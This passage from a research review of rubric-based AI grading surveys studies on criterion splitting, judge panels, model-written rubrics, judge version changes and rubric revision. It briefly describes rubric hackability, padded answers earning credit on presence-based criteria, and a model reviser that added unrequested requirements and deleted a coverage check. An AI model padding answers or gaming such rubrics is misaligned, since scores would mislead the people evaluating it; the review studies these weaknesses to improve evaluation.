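Peng and colleagues found that the effect of putting several criteria in one request depended on the text being judged. On research reports, accuracy changed only slightly, sometimes for the better. On coding logs, every judge they tested became less accurate once a request held four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. The evidence in a log is scattered among tool calls, edits and failed attempts, so each criterion may require its own search.

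Length can't be the only factor, because *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect on a benchmark of everyday instructions, each with its own yes/no questions. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human graders was 0.464 when each question was sent in a separate request and 0.167 when all the questions were sent together. In the combined format, it leaned heavily towards "yes". The study's only judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, date from 2024, and newer models may handle lists better. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested more recent judges, mostly on short texts, and reached the same main conclusions with either format. Separate requests cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, so they seem worth paying for when the text is long or the judge is weak.

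### Repeated votes and panels

A developer can also ask the judge several times and take the majority verdict. Like extra criteria in the formula above, repeated votes average out independent errors but not shared ones. Peng and colleagues found that voting helped more on coding logs than on reports, and that most of the gain came within three to five votes. After that, the remaining errors were mostly ones the judge made every time. Repeated runs can also show which verdicts to send to a person. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* ran its judge ten times per answer and made its grading more reliable by deferring the cases on which the runs disagreed.

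A panel of different models should do better if its members make different mistakes. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three leading judges overlapped by 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding logs. If overlap means the share of cases missed by at least one judge in a pair that both missed, independent judges with the same accuracies would overlap by roughly 4% and 7%. On that reading, the judges shared mistakes three to four times as often as they would by chance.

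Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges shared errors much more often on generic criteria with ordered levels. They took the 84 most confident errors made by Jev, a classifier that outputs probabilities rather than text. Three ordinary AI judges graded the same cases, and 96.0% of their verdicts matched Jev's wrong answer. About 50% would have matched if the judges had shared only general tendencies, such as harshness on a particular criterion. Many of these errors are debatable, since human raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 cases that had more than one rater. Still, no panel that took the median verdict clearly beat the best single judge.

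### Altered answers and reversed criteria

Changing an answer in a known way shows whether its score responds as it should. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu altered answers to HealthBench and WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, by negating sentences, deleting them at random or adding irrelevant ones. Negating more sentences lowered scores steeply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Adding irrelevant text had much less effect. Often more than 35% of the sentences had to be affected before the score fell by 25%.

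When a padded answer scores well, the judge may be making few mistakes. A presence-based criterion, which rewards an answer for containing something, is still met however much padding surrounds the required fact. Adding more criteria of this kind would not help. The rubric needs a penalty for irrelevant text or an absence-based criterion, which rewards an answer for avoiding something. The size of the penalty should depend on how much the padding bothers the reader.

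Another test changes the criterion and keeps the answer the same. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Mistral-7B, reverse the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations, which should have changed every verdict. The judge changed its verdict in the right direction for only 16.8% of answers written by one model and 32.2% of those written by another. The researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand, so most of the errors were probably the judge's. It may have responded to the general quality of the answer or overlooked the negation.

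Current judges can also misgrade criteria that contain a negation. One shared HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer does not ask the user for more information. In preliminary checks for *Agreement Without Alignment*, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply consisting entirely of such questions failed this criterion, then marked it as met. GPT-6 Luna also marked it as met, without giving a reason. Most HealthBench penalties, such as the one for doubling a warfarin dose, avoid this problem because they describe the bad behavior directly, so the judge only has to decide whether it occurred.

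### Adding examples and explanation to a criterion

A rubric can also be made more detailed by lengthening each criterion. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of doing this with expert-written criteria for research reports, using three AI judges and nine human annotators. Adding a few short examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant policy, raised agreement between judges and humans by 1 to 4 points on macro-F1. Having a language model expand each criterion with qualifiers and examples lowered agreement by 15 to 22 points. On reports by Gemini's research system, for example, macro-F1 fell from 0.760 to 0.564. The paper describes the loss as 15–20%, but relative to the starting values it was 26–34%.

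This probably happened because the longer criteria no longer meant the same thing as the originals. For example, a model might expand "cites a relevant study" into "cites a recent, peer-reviewed study and explains its method". A report that the human annotators accepted could then fail, even if the judge applied the new wording perfectly. The expansions also contained examples, so examples alone don't guarantee better agreement.

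Huynh and colleagues kept the human grades and edited only the judge's instructions. For student essays, they added context and three sample essays (good, middling and poor) and put each criterion in a separate request. GPT-4o's agreement with human graders rose on all 13 criteria, compared with grading the criteria together under the original instructions. The largest gain was for word choice, from 0.439 to 0.554, but some gains were tiny.

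Adding examples to the separate requests did not clearly help on the everyday instructions, each of which had its own yes/no questions. Agreement rose from 0.464 to 0.471 for GPT-4o and fell from 0.445 to 0.426 for Llama. The examples were responses to other instructions, graded on other questions. This suggests that an example has to illustrate the criterion being graded. Such examples can be written once for a generic rubric, but an item-specific rubric needs new ones for every item.

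Huynh and colleagues also conclude that complexity lowers agreement, but the evidence for this is weaker. Splitting the overall grade into criteria helped GPT-4o on the essay task whose rubric combined the most interdependent judgments, but mostly did not help on two tasks with simpler rubrics. The three tasks also differed in other ways. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) offers some support. It compared grading methods on original, reordered and paraphrased rubrics, and the methods differed less in their sensitivity to these changes when the rubric was short and simple.

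### Rewriting the criteria that judges dispute

If several judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be ambiguous. *Agreement Without Alignment* tested whether developers could use such disagreement to find and repair ambiguous criteria without paying for human labels. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, divided the grading guidelines of three benchmarks into 75 clauses, and five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google used them to grade a development sample. Given the disputed answers and the judges' reasons, the editor then rewrote the clauses on which pairs of judges most often disagreed, but no more than half of the clauses for any one quality. Where possible, it added examples of answers that all five judges had passed or failed.

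For comparison, the editor did the same to an equal number (23) of randomly chosen clauses from the rest. The judges also graded with the original guidelines, the undivided guidelines after a single general rewrite, the list of clauses before any rewriting, and a published judging method. This took 129,770 requests. The researchers fixed nine comparisons in advance. They counted a change in the judges' agreement with one another only if Krippendorff's alpha moved by at least 0.05 and the confidence interval excluded zero.

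| Benchmark | Change in alpha from the original | Change in alpha from the random edits | Change in agreement with humans from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| Chatbot replies | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

Only the two changes in alpha on news summaries met the standard. The judges agreed more with each other because the editor had rewritten the disputed clauses, since editing other clauses had little effect. But their agreement with the experts did not improve. The interval for that change ran from −0.037 to +0.021, so any improvement was probably small. The drop on HealthBench was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On all three benchmarks, agreement with humans was slightly lower after editing the disputed clauses than after editing randomly chosen ones, though each difference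 could be due to chance.

The editor had no way to know which reading the human graders had used. Suppose three judges read a clause as the humans did and two read it differently. The majority verdict is correct. If the rewrite adopts the other reading, all five judges agree on the wrong verdict. The rewrite has replaced independent error with shared error, which no panel can average out.

The null results on the other two benchmarks are weaker evidence. On HealthBench, the editor changed only five of the 34 shared criteria, which affected 15% of the cases. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, so agreement on summaries might improve less with a more varied panel. None of the rubrics was item-specific, but the same problem should arise whenever an editor has to guess what a criterion's author meant.

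The single general rewrite did not detectably change agreement with humans on any benchmark, whereas ResearchRubrics reported large losses. This may be because the editor in this study was told not to add new requirements. The researchers suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then settling their meaning with a few human labels or the original annotator instructions.

### Dropping them instead

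*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also looks for criteria on which judges disagree, but removes them. It scores each criterion as (1 + number of answers on which all judges agree) ÷ (2 + number of answers graded) and keeps the criterion if the score is at least 0.80. With ten answers, a criterion is kept if the judges are unanimous on nine (0.83) and removed if they are unanimous on only eight (0.75).

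Requiring all judges to agree on every answer would discard many good criteria by chance. Three judges who each err independently on 4.5% of answers agree on a given answer 87% of the time, but they agree on all ten answers only about 25% of the time.

On a set of legal tasks, filtering raised the kappa between the judges' majority verdict and human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. The second figure excludes the disputed criteria, so some improvement is to be expected, and the result is not directly comparable with that of rewriting, even though it looks better. A legal criterion's filter score was also a poor guide to whether the judges agreed with the human labels on it, with a correlation of only 0.13.

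Dropping the criteria that judges disagree about also narrows what the rubric covers. The filter kept 286 of 624 criteria on one set of financial tasks and 81 of 195 on another. If the judges disagree most about criteria such as "weighs the risks fairly", the remaining rubric may check little more than whether certain facts appear. Filtering also can't remove leniency that all the judges share. On the legal tasks, the judges marked between 55.6% and 62.9% of criteria as met, while the human graders marked 47.1%.

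## Can a model write the rubric?

Models can write rubrics that catch badly flawed answers, but their rubrics often leave out the requirements that experts care about most. On one set of difficult comparisons, seven AI judges picked the better answer an average of 56% of the time with rubrics they wrote themselves and 83% with human-written ones.

Chen and colleagues report that models now write most rubrics. Developers use model-written rubrics because an expert would have to write a new one for every item. *GenRubric* (2026), which trains a model to write rubrics, starts with about 207,000 examples. If an expert spent one hour on each, far less than the ClinConsensus physicians needed, writing all the rubrics would take about a hundred years of full-time work.

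### Ways of generating a rubric

The simplest method is to give a model the question and ask for criteria. Skalnes and colleagues prompted for yes/no criteria that each measure one thing, do not overlap, and together cover everything a physician would care about. The method works for any question, but the rubric can contain only what the model already knows. If the model doesn't know a drug's dose, for example, the most specific criterion it can write is "states the correct dose".

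A reference answer supplies the missing facts. The model then has to work out which features of that answer are necessary and which are specific to one way of solving the problem.

Other methods show the model a good answer and a bad one and ask it to write criteria that separate them. One such method, OpenRubrics, then filters the rubrics for consistency with known preferences (Yang and colleagues, *Rubrics on Trial*). Contrasting answers don't always help, though. *Learning to judge* had models write one rubric for a whole dataset, with and without examples of good and bad outputs. With the examples, the share of Llama 3.3's criteria that corresponded to human ones rose from 73% to 94%, but GPT-4o's fell from 86% to 68%.

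A model can also use expert rubrics for similar questions as examples. For each HealthBench question, Dhole retrieved the 20 most similar questions and showed their physician-written rubrics to the generator, Qwen3-14B. The share of physicians' criteria with no close counterpart in the generated rubrics was 41% with these examples, down from 56% with the question alone. The examples also led the model to generate more criteria that repeated one another.

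Dhole then scored physicians' answers with the generated rubrics and with the physicians' own rubrics. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43 when the model saw only the question, 0.47 with randomly chosen examples and 0.50 with similar ones. It rose to 0.55 when the model wrote the rubric without reasoning first. Training the model on physicians' rubrics gave a correlation of 0.46, so showing it similar examples worked better than training it.

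One of Dhole's examples suggests that the rubrics generated from the question alone may have done badly because they penalized good answers. A woman in labor at a rural health post without a surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The generated rubric has ten criteria, and the five with negative points all describe good behavior. For instance, an answer loses 4 points if it "does not downplay the urgency of complications". The positive points add up to 17 and the negative ones to −17, so an answer that met every criterion would score zero. If this mistake was common, it would help explain why physicians' answers averaged −0.04 under these rubrics and 0.37 under the physicians' own. A developer could easily check for reversed signs, and larger models may make the mistake less often.

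Some methods also revise the first draft. *RubricArmor* (2026), for example, refines generated rubrics to catch errors that the original criteria let through.

### How much do human-written rubrics add?

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one. The questions cover general chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. Two annotators independently wrote yes/no criteria for each question without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most of the final rubrics have four to six criteria.

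Each judge then compared the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had generated from the question, and with the human rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from own to human (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
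| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

The average improvement over these seven judges is 26 percentage points, a relative increase of 47%. The 27% improvement that Chen and colleagues cite is therefore in percentage points.

The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs that were difficult in some way, including many in which the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident. That is why two judges without a rubric scored below 50%, worse than guessing. The result shows what a good rubric can add when the worse answer looks better.

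Some generated rubrics rewarded the wrong thing. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed a 3% rate over one that asked for the rate. The accuracy gap between generated and human rubrics was largest on safety questions, where the better answer is often a refusal. With one method of writing rubrics, Gemini 3 Flash picked the better answer in 25% of safety pairs using its own rubrics and 91% using the human ones.

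More computation didn't solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% whether it used four generated rubrics per question or 32, and asking it to refine its rubric made almost no difference. But with just two randomly chosen criteria from the human rubric, it reached 75%, so it could evidently apply good criteria but had trouble generating them.

Zhang and colleagues also matched the criteria one by one. Five generation methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human one. They call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh, because sensible criteria can also go unmatched. One method wrote an average of 15 criteria per question. If a human rubric has five and each matches only one generated criterion, at least ten of the 15 will go unmatched. These rates also depend on what counts as a match. When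 Skalnes and colleagues required one criterion to logically imply the other, a combined measure of coverage and precision fell from about 0.5 to 0.1 for the same rubrics.

### Drafts that copy the reference answer

Rubrics generated from a reference answer can have the opposite problem and require too much. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied software patches at Google. For each of 50 bugs, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the bug report and the correct fix, then drafted a rubric for judging other fixes, which developers revised. The same model then used the rubrics to label 115 AI-written patches as valid or invalid. All 115 had passed the test that exposed the bug, but three human raters found only 44 valid.

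Developers changed 44 of the 50 draft rubrics, removing text from 39 and adding text to only three. The drafts often required extras such as additional tests, and ten had to be changed to accept correct fixes that differed from the reference.

With the unrevised drafts, the judge's kappa against the human labels was 0.38, and it accepted only 29 of the 44 valid patches. After revision, kappa rose to 0.57 and the judge accepted 41 of the valid patches, while accepted invalid patches rose only from about 19 to 22. On the 81 patches where the raters had agreed from the start, kappa rose from 0.52 to 0.75. When the judge had the correct fix but no rubric, kappa was 0.39, so the unrevised drafts, which were written from that fix, did not improve agreement with the human labels.

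Some of the improvement came from the study design, because the raters used the revised rubrics when they labeled the patches. In a pilot study, three raters each judged 52 patches twice, first with their own rubric and then with a colleague's. Each rater's two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.49. Changing the rubric can therefore change many of a person's verdicts, and a judge will tend to agree more with people who use the same rubric, whether or not it is better. Having the raters work without a shared rubric would remove this advantage, but their labels would be a much noisier standard. In the pilot, raters using their own rubrics agreed with one another at a kappa of only 0.31.

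### Editing answers to fit one rubric

Choosing between two answers and improving one are different tasks. If a developer trains a model on a generated rubric, answers that improve under that rubric should also improve by an expert's standard. Skalnes and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. GPT-5.6 Terra answered the 105 HealthBench questions in their sample, 15 from each of seven themes.
2. Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Opus-5 each wrote a rubric for every question, without seeing the answer.
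3. GPT-5.6 Terra edited each of its answers to meet every criterion in one rubric, or to fail every criterion, while changing as little else as possible.
4. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the original and edited answers with the other rubric. For edits based on a generated rubric, this was the physicians' rubric, and vice versa.

They then divided the net number of criteria that changed by the number that could have changed. If an answer met eight of the physicians' criteria before an edit and three afterward, it lost five of the eight, or 63%.

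| The edited answer | Effect on the other rubric |
|---|---|
| Fails every generated criterion | Loses 55–70% of the physicians' criteria it had met |
| Fails every physicians' criterion | Loses 40–65% of the generated criteria it had met |
| Meets every generated criterion | Gains 11% of the physicians' criteria it had missed with Opus-5 rubrics, and no significant gain with the others |
| Meets every physicians' criterion | Significant gain only on Qwen's rubrics |

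For example, suppose an answer tells the 50 kg user to take 500 mg and to ask a pharmacist before adding other medicines. A physician's rubric and a model's rubric both require these two points. The physician's also requires a six-hour gap between doses, while the model's requires advice to take the drug with food. Editing the answer to fail the model's rubric removes both shared points, so its score on the physician's rubric drops from two out of three to zero. If the answer is instead edited to meet the model's rubric, it gains the advice about food, but its score on the physician's rubric stays at two.

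A developer could therefore use the model's rubric to detect an update that made the answers worse. But training on it would teach the model to mention food and not the six-hour gap. Correlations between scores would not reveal this problem. Scores from Qwen's rubrics correlated moderately with scores from the physicians' rubrics, but meeting Qwen's criteria did not improve results on the physicians' criteria.

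Other results from the study fit this explanation. Generated criteria that the original answer met were more similar to the physicians' criteria than those it missed (about 4.5 against 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 9). Skalnes and colleagues also edited answers for one generated criterion at a time. When they edited an answer to meet a criterion it had missed, it improved on none of the physicians' criteria in 82–87% of cases. When they edited an answer to fail a criterion it had met, it lost nothing on the physicians' rubric in only 47–57% of cases.

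The losses of 55–70% probably overstate how well generated rubrics detect decline. Answers edited to fail a generated rubric kept only 42% of their length on average, despite the instruction to make minimal edits. Cutting more than half of an answer would lower its score on almost any reasonable rubric. A comparison with answers cut at random would show how much of the loss this explains. The single-criterion edits are better evidence because those that broke a criterion kept 92% of the length.

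The small gains may understate the value of generated rubrics in training. An editor that changes as little as possible only adds the missing point. Training could also change a model's general habits, such as how often it asks for missing information, and this might improve answers in ways the rubric doesn't cover. Skalnes and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work trained models on generated rubrics and reported gains on expert ones. Their main results also come from one strong answering model. The difference between losses and gains appeared with most other models they tried, but not with Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20.

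The experiment doesn't show that the physicians' rubrics were better either. Meeting the physicians' criteria mostly didn't raise scores on the generated rubrics, so the two lists diverge once an answer has covered the basics. Two physicians' rubrics might diverge in the same way, so a second physician's rubric for each question would make the experiment much easier to interpret.

### Does one model's rubric work for another?

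Chen and colleagues cite GER-Eval, the experiment in *Learning to judge*, as evidence that generated rubrics are consistent within a model but not across models. They conclude that writing a rubric once and using it with every model is a mistake, which is a broader conclusion than the data support.

The experiment used five models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and four datasets with human scores. Each model wrote a generic rubric of five to eight criteria for each dataset. It then scored outputs with its own rubric, once with sample scores as a guide and once without. The correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.95 and averaged 0.71. The average was 0.76 with human-written rubrics, so the models were no more consistent when they used their own.

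Rubrics transferred between models better for chatbot replies than for summaries of biomedical papers. When different models scored the replies with Llama's rubric, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.73 to 0.81 on every criterion. With GPT-4o's rubric, it ranged from 0.39 for creativity to 0.78 for depth. For the summaries, alpha was close to zero with either rubric (−0.11 to 0.18).

Even with human-written criteria, the models' scores for the biomedical summaries had a correlation of at most 0.30 with human scores. These models probably could not judge biomedical summaries well whether a human or a model wrote the rubric. An item-specific rubric that listed the facts each summary should contain might have helped, but the experiment didn't include one.

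### How rubrics fail

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubric faults into nine types, called the Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT). The first three in the table make grades less reliable, and the other six make them less valid. The examples are invented.

| Fault | Example for the 50 kg user |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Explains the dose well" |
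| Ungrounded verification | "States the correct dose", without giving the dose |
| Several requirements in one | "States the dose, the gap between doses and the daily maximum" |
| Missing criterion | Nothing about the gap between doses |
| Misalignment | "Describes how the drug was discovered" |
| Rigidity | Accepts "500 mg" but not "half a gram" |
| Redundancy | Two criteria that both ask for 500 mg |
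| Hackability | "Mentions at least five safety considerations" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | 2 points for the dose and 8 for a friendly tone |

The rubric for the savings question lacked a criterion about the missing interest rate, and many of the patch drafts were too rigid. Experts make mistakes too. In the physicians' rubric for the woman in labor, one criterion gives 7 points for saying that "light pressure" may help prolonged labor, and another deducts 10 for recommending "light abdominal pressure".

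A model might in principle find these faults, but current models are poor at it. Aich and colleagues damaged 60 expert rubrics, each in eight ways, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault. It was right 56.7% of the time, and it recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A simple classifier that used 17 measurements of each rubric identified the fault 75% of the time. But the classifier had an unfair advantage, because it was given the changes in those measurements from the undamaged version. A rubric that was faulty from the start has no undamaged version to compare against.

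Aich and colleagues also report that 10 of 48 expert rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. A panel of five expert roles, all played by GPT-5.5, decided which criteria were essential. The finding therefore shows that the model's judgments differed from the experts' weights, and the experts may have been right.

AI judges also disagree with one another about which criteria are faulty. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) applied an earlier, eight-type version of RIFT to 1,135 physician-written criteria from HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of conversations with clinicians. Individual judges flagged between 11% and 30% of the criteria as combining several requirements, and between 2% and 42% of the rubrics as hackable. The average kappa between judges was only 0.08 to 0.30 for each type of fault, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 when they used the same criteria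 to grade answers. If a developer asks a single model to check a rubric, the faults it reports will therefore depend heavily on which model they chose.

Dixit and Hosseini tested whether one of these faults affected scores by splitting combined criteria into separate ones and dividing the points equally. Splitting criteria that asked for "at least one of" several things lowered scores by 8 to 16 points on the conversations that contained them, because one item no longer earned full credit. Splitting those that asked for "all of" several things raised scores by 19 points, because partial answers now earned some points. The ranking of six models stayed the same. Splitting isn't always an improvement. If a physician wanted the answer to name either of two suitable clinics, for example, an answer that names one deserves full credit.

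## Does a tailored rubric keep an AI judge's standard steady over time?

An item-specific rubric made of narrow yes/no criteria probably keeps scores steadier when one judge model replaces another. It can't keep the standard steady when someone rewrites the rubric. In one experiment, unchecked rewriting changed the pass rate far more than changing the judge did.

### Rater drift among human examiners

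Human examiners' standards can shift even when the rubric stays the same. Borowiec and Castle (2019), in *Using Rater Cognition to Improve Generalizability of an Assessment of Scientific Argumentation*, describe rater drift as raters applying different scoring criteria over time. An exam board can check for drift by comparing raters' scores with one another, or with experts' scores on a fixed set of answers. If all the raters become more lenient together, their scores still agree, so only the comparison with experts' scores reveals the change.

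The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) compares schoolchildren's results across years, so a change in marking could look like a change in what children know. Each written-answer question has its own scoring guide, which makes the guides item-specific rubrics. According to NCES, the federal statistics agency responsible for NAEP, scorers train on one question and one guide at a time. To check for drift, they also re-mark old answers, a procedure called trend scoring:

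1. NAEP keeps a set of answers from an earlier assessment, with their original scores.
2. Scorers mark old answers before they start on new ones, and continue to mark some throughout the scoring period.
3. Supervisors check how often the old and new scores match exactly. The figure should be within 8% of the agreement between scorers in the earlier year for two- and three-point questions, and within 10% for longer ones.
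4. Supervisors also compare the average scores. If the difference is too large, scoring stops until the trainer and supervisor have a plan, which usually means discussing answers or retraining the scorers.

For the last step, NCES's *t statistics* gives the formula

t = average of (new score − old score) ÷ (standard deviation of those differences ÷ √number of answers)

and sets the limit at ±1.5. Suppose scorers re-mark 500 answers on a scale from 0 to 2. They match the old score on 375, go one point lower on 72 and one point higher on 53. Agreement of 75% might be normal for that question, but t is −1.7, so scoring stops. The limit is deliberately strict, and NCES estimates that about 15% of comparisons would exceed it without any real drift.

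The choice of old answers can also make a steady standard appear to have changed. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) shows that both exact agreement and t can mislead when a programme selects old answers by their original scores. Suppose half of all answers to a one-point question earn the point, and any two scorers agree 80% of the time. If 80% of the re-marked answers originally earned the point, only 68% will earn it the second time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), even though nobody's standard has changed. Reweighting the sample corrects the averages, but the usual significance tests may still be unreliable.

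Scorers also mark short calibration sets, usually five to ten answers, at the start of a shift and after any break longer than fifteen minutes, according to NAEP's *Calibration of Scoring Raters* (2007). These checks suggest that a question's scoring guide alone doesn't keep human scorers to a constant standard.

### Replacing the judge

If an AI judge's model and settings stay fixed, its standard should too. But developers regularly switch to newer models, and a company that hosts a model can change or withdraw it.

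*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how switching affects essay scores, with hypotheses fixed before data collection. Twelve AI judges from four providers marked 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school exam, three times each. They used a generic 1,000-point rubric covering five competencies. Most of the judges also marked 1,400 English essays from four sets, each with its own scoring guide.

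The judges differed greatly in severity. On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest 189 points below. Using generalizability theory, Sunkavalli attributed 17% of the variance in scores to these differences. On the English essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges was 15–33% of the scale, while two trained humans differed by about 1%. The judges differed this much even though each set had its own guide, but these guides asked for one overall grade rather than separate yes/no verdicts.

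Each of the twelve judges was consistent with itself, reaching a reliability of 0.80 with one or two runs per essay. But on three of the four English sets, even the best judge's errors were larger than the typical difference between two trained humans.

The results on the halo effect were less clear. The planned comparison suggested that AI judges might show more of it than humans, but the judges and humans had scored different essays. When Sunkavalli compared them on the same essays, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters. Scoring each competency in a separate request roughly halved the effect.

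All five version changes shifted the scores by more than chance could explain. In the table, a negative gap means the judge was harsher than the human markers, and agreement is measured by quadratic weighted kappa.

| Change of judge | Average gap from human marks (points) | Agreement with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | −101 → −56 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −56 → −189 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
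| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −127 → −147 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | −148 → −23 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 | +30 → −40 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

Newer versions were harsher in three cases and more lenient in two. For Claude and Nova, agreement with the human marks rose when the judge's average mark moved towards them and fell when it moved away. The Llama change had no clear effect on agreement. Sonnet 4.6 ordered the essays about as well as Sonnet 4.5 but marked them all lower, which makes the change look like a serious loss of quality. The judge's correlation with human marks, which ignores overall strictness, rose slightly from 0.51 to 0.53.

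A school that made this switch would see its average fall by 133 points with no change in the students' writing. Adjusting each version's scores with 100 human-marked essays removed the false decline on average, with a typical error of about 7 points. But the adjustment wouldn't transfer to other tasks, because Sonnet 4.6 was on average harsher than Sonnet 4.5 by 13% of the scale on the Brazilian essays and more lenient by about 3% on the English ones.

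Adjusting the average also can't correct every kind of change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how older and newer versions of three open-weight models scored proposals for machine learning research. The new Qwen model was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient, which a developer could largely correct. With the new Mistral model, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. It gave 93% of all the proposals the same score, so no adjustment could rank those proposals against each other.

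When Zhang and Yang asked the Mistral model to list defects without giving a score, its lists separated flawed proposals from sound ones at least as well as the old version's did. It went wrong only when it turned its findings into a single score. With a rubric of separate yes/no verdicts, the model skips this step because ordinary code calculates the score.

### Criteria that change while people grade

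People also change their minds about what they want. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool for building automatic checks of a model's outputs. The main task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they often worked out those criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Sometimes they wanted a new criterion after seeing a new kind of mistake, and sometimes they reinterpreted an existing one. Two participants at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how common these outputs were, they wanted to accept outputs in which most entities were proper nouns. One participant graded some outputs as bad only to stay consistent with earlier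 grades, even though they no longer thought the outputs were bad.

A study of nine people who spent about an hour on a supplied task can't show how common this is, and experts grading work in their own field may have firmer standards. Still, the observation fits NAEP's practice of letting criteria change while people are learning what answers look like, then keeping them mostly fixed. According to NCES's *NAEP Item Scoring Process*, committees review each guide against real answers from a pilot test, which collects about 500 answers per question. After the first full use, the guide rarely changes, and staff record how they handled new kinds of answers.

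People who write item-specific rubrics for AI judges often see far fewer answers. RubricBench's annotators, for example, wrote their criteria without seeing any. If rubric writers later revise a criterion, the old and new scores no longer measure quite the same thing, even if the revision is an improvement. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) therefore derives scoring rules from outputs that people have compared, instead of asking users to state all their criteria in advance.

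### Rewriting the rubric

Developers also ask models to improve rubrics, and some update them deliberately during training. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, tested what repeated review by a model does to a rubric's standard. In their main task, an AI agent inspects one of 12 invented cloud computing systems and reports its security weaknesses. Each system has its own yes/no checks, and a report passes only if it meets all of them. The researchers planted the flaws in the reports, so they knew the right verdict on each. They used three measures:

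- correct passed: the share of correct reports that pass
- flawed caught: the share of flawed reports that fail
- unplanned caught: among reports that omit a real weakness the rubric's author didn't know about, the share that fail

The first rubric had six hand-written checks per system. A Claude model then reviewed it for ambiguities and gaps over four rounds, without seeing any correct verdicts. The table shows the "correct passed" measure for one series of revisions by Claude Opus 5.5, with three models as judges.

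| Rubric | Haiku 5.5 as judge | Sonnet 5.5 as judge | Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| After four unchecked rounds | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| After four rounds with checks on each change | 97.2% | 94.4% | 91.7% |

The reviser had added requirements that were not part of the task, mostly that a report give advice on fixing the weaknesses. Because a report had to meet every check, one added requirement was enough to fail a good report. Averaging the criteria, as HealthBench does, would reduce the damage. A report that met six of seven equally weighted criteria would still score 0.86.

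Review could also make a rubric too lenient. A second rubric, which Opus had corrected after seeing 36 reports and their correct verdicts, asked whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system. During later reviews, Opus deleted this check for nearly every system, once calling it vague. The share of unplanned flaws the judge caught then fell from 100% to 25% in one series and 8% in another. The judge still caught every planted flaw it had caught before, so a test with only those flaws would not have shown the change.

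The same thing happened on RAGTruth, a public dataset of answers that people had checked for unsupported claims. A rubric corrected with human verdicts passed 71% of the faithful answers, but 48% after two rounds of review by Opus.

Asgari and colleagues then tested ways to approve or reject each change. To find which checks mattered, they divided the responsibility for each failed report equally among the checks it failed. A report that failed two checks counted as half a failure for each. Their best procedure blocked three kinds of change:

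- deleting or rewriting a check that came from a person or from labeled reports
- deleting a check that was the only one to catch some flawed report
- adding a check that failed a correct report

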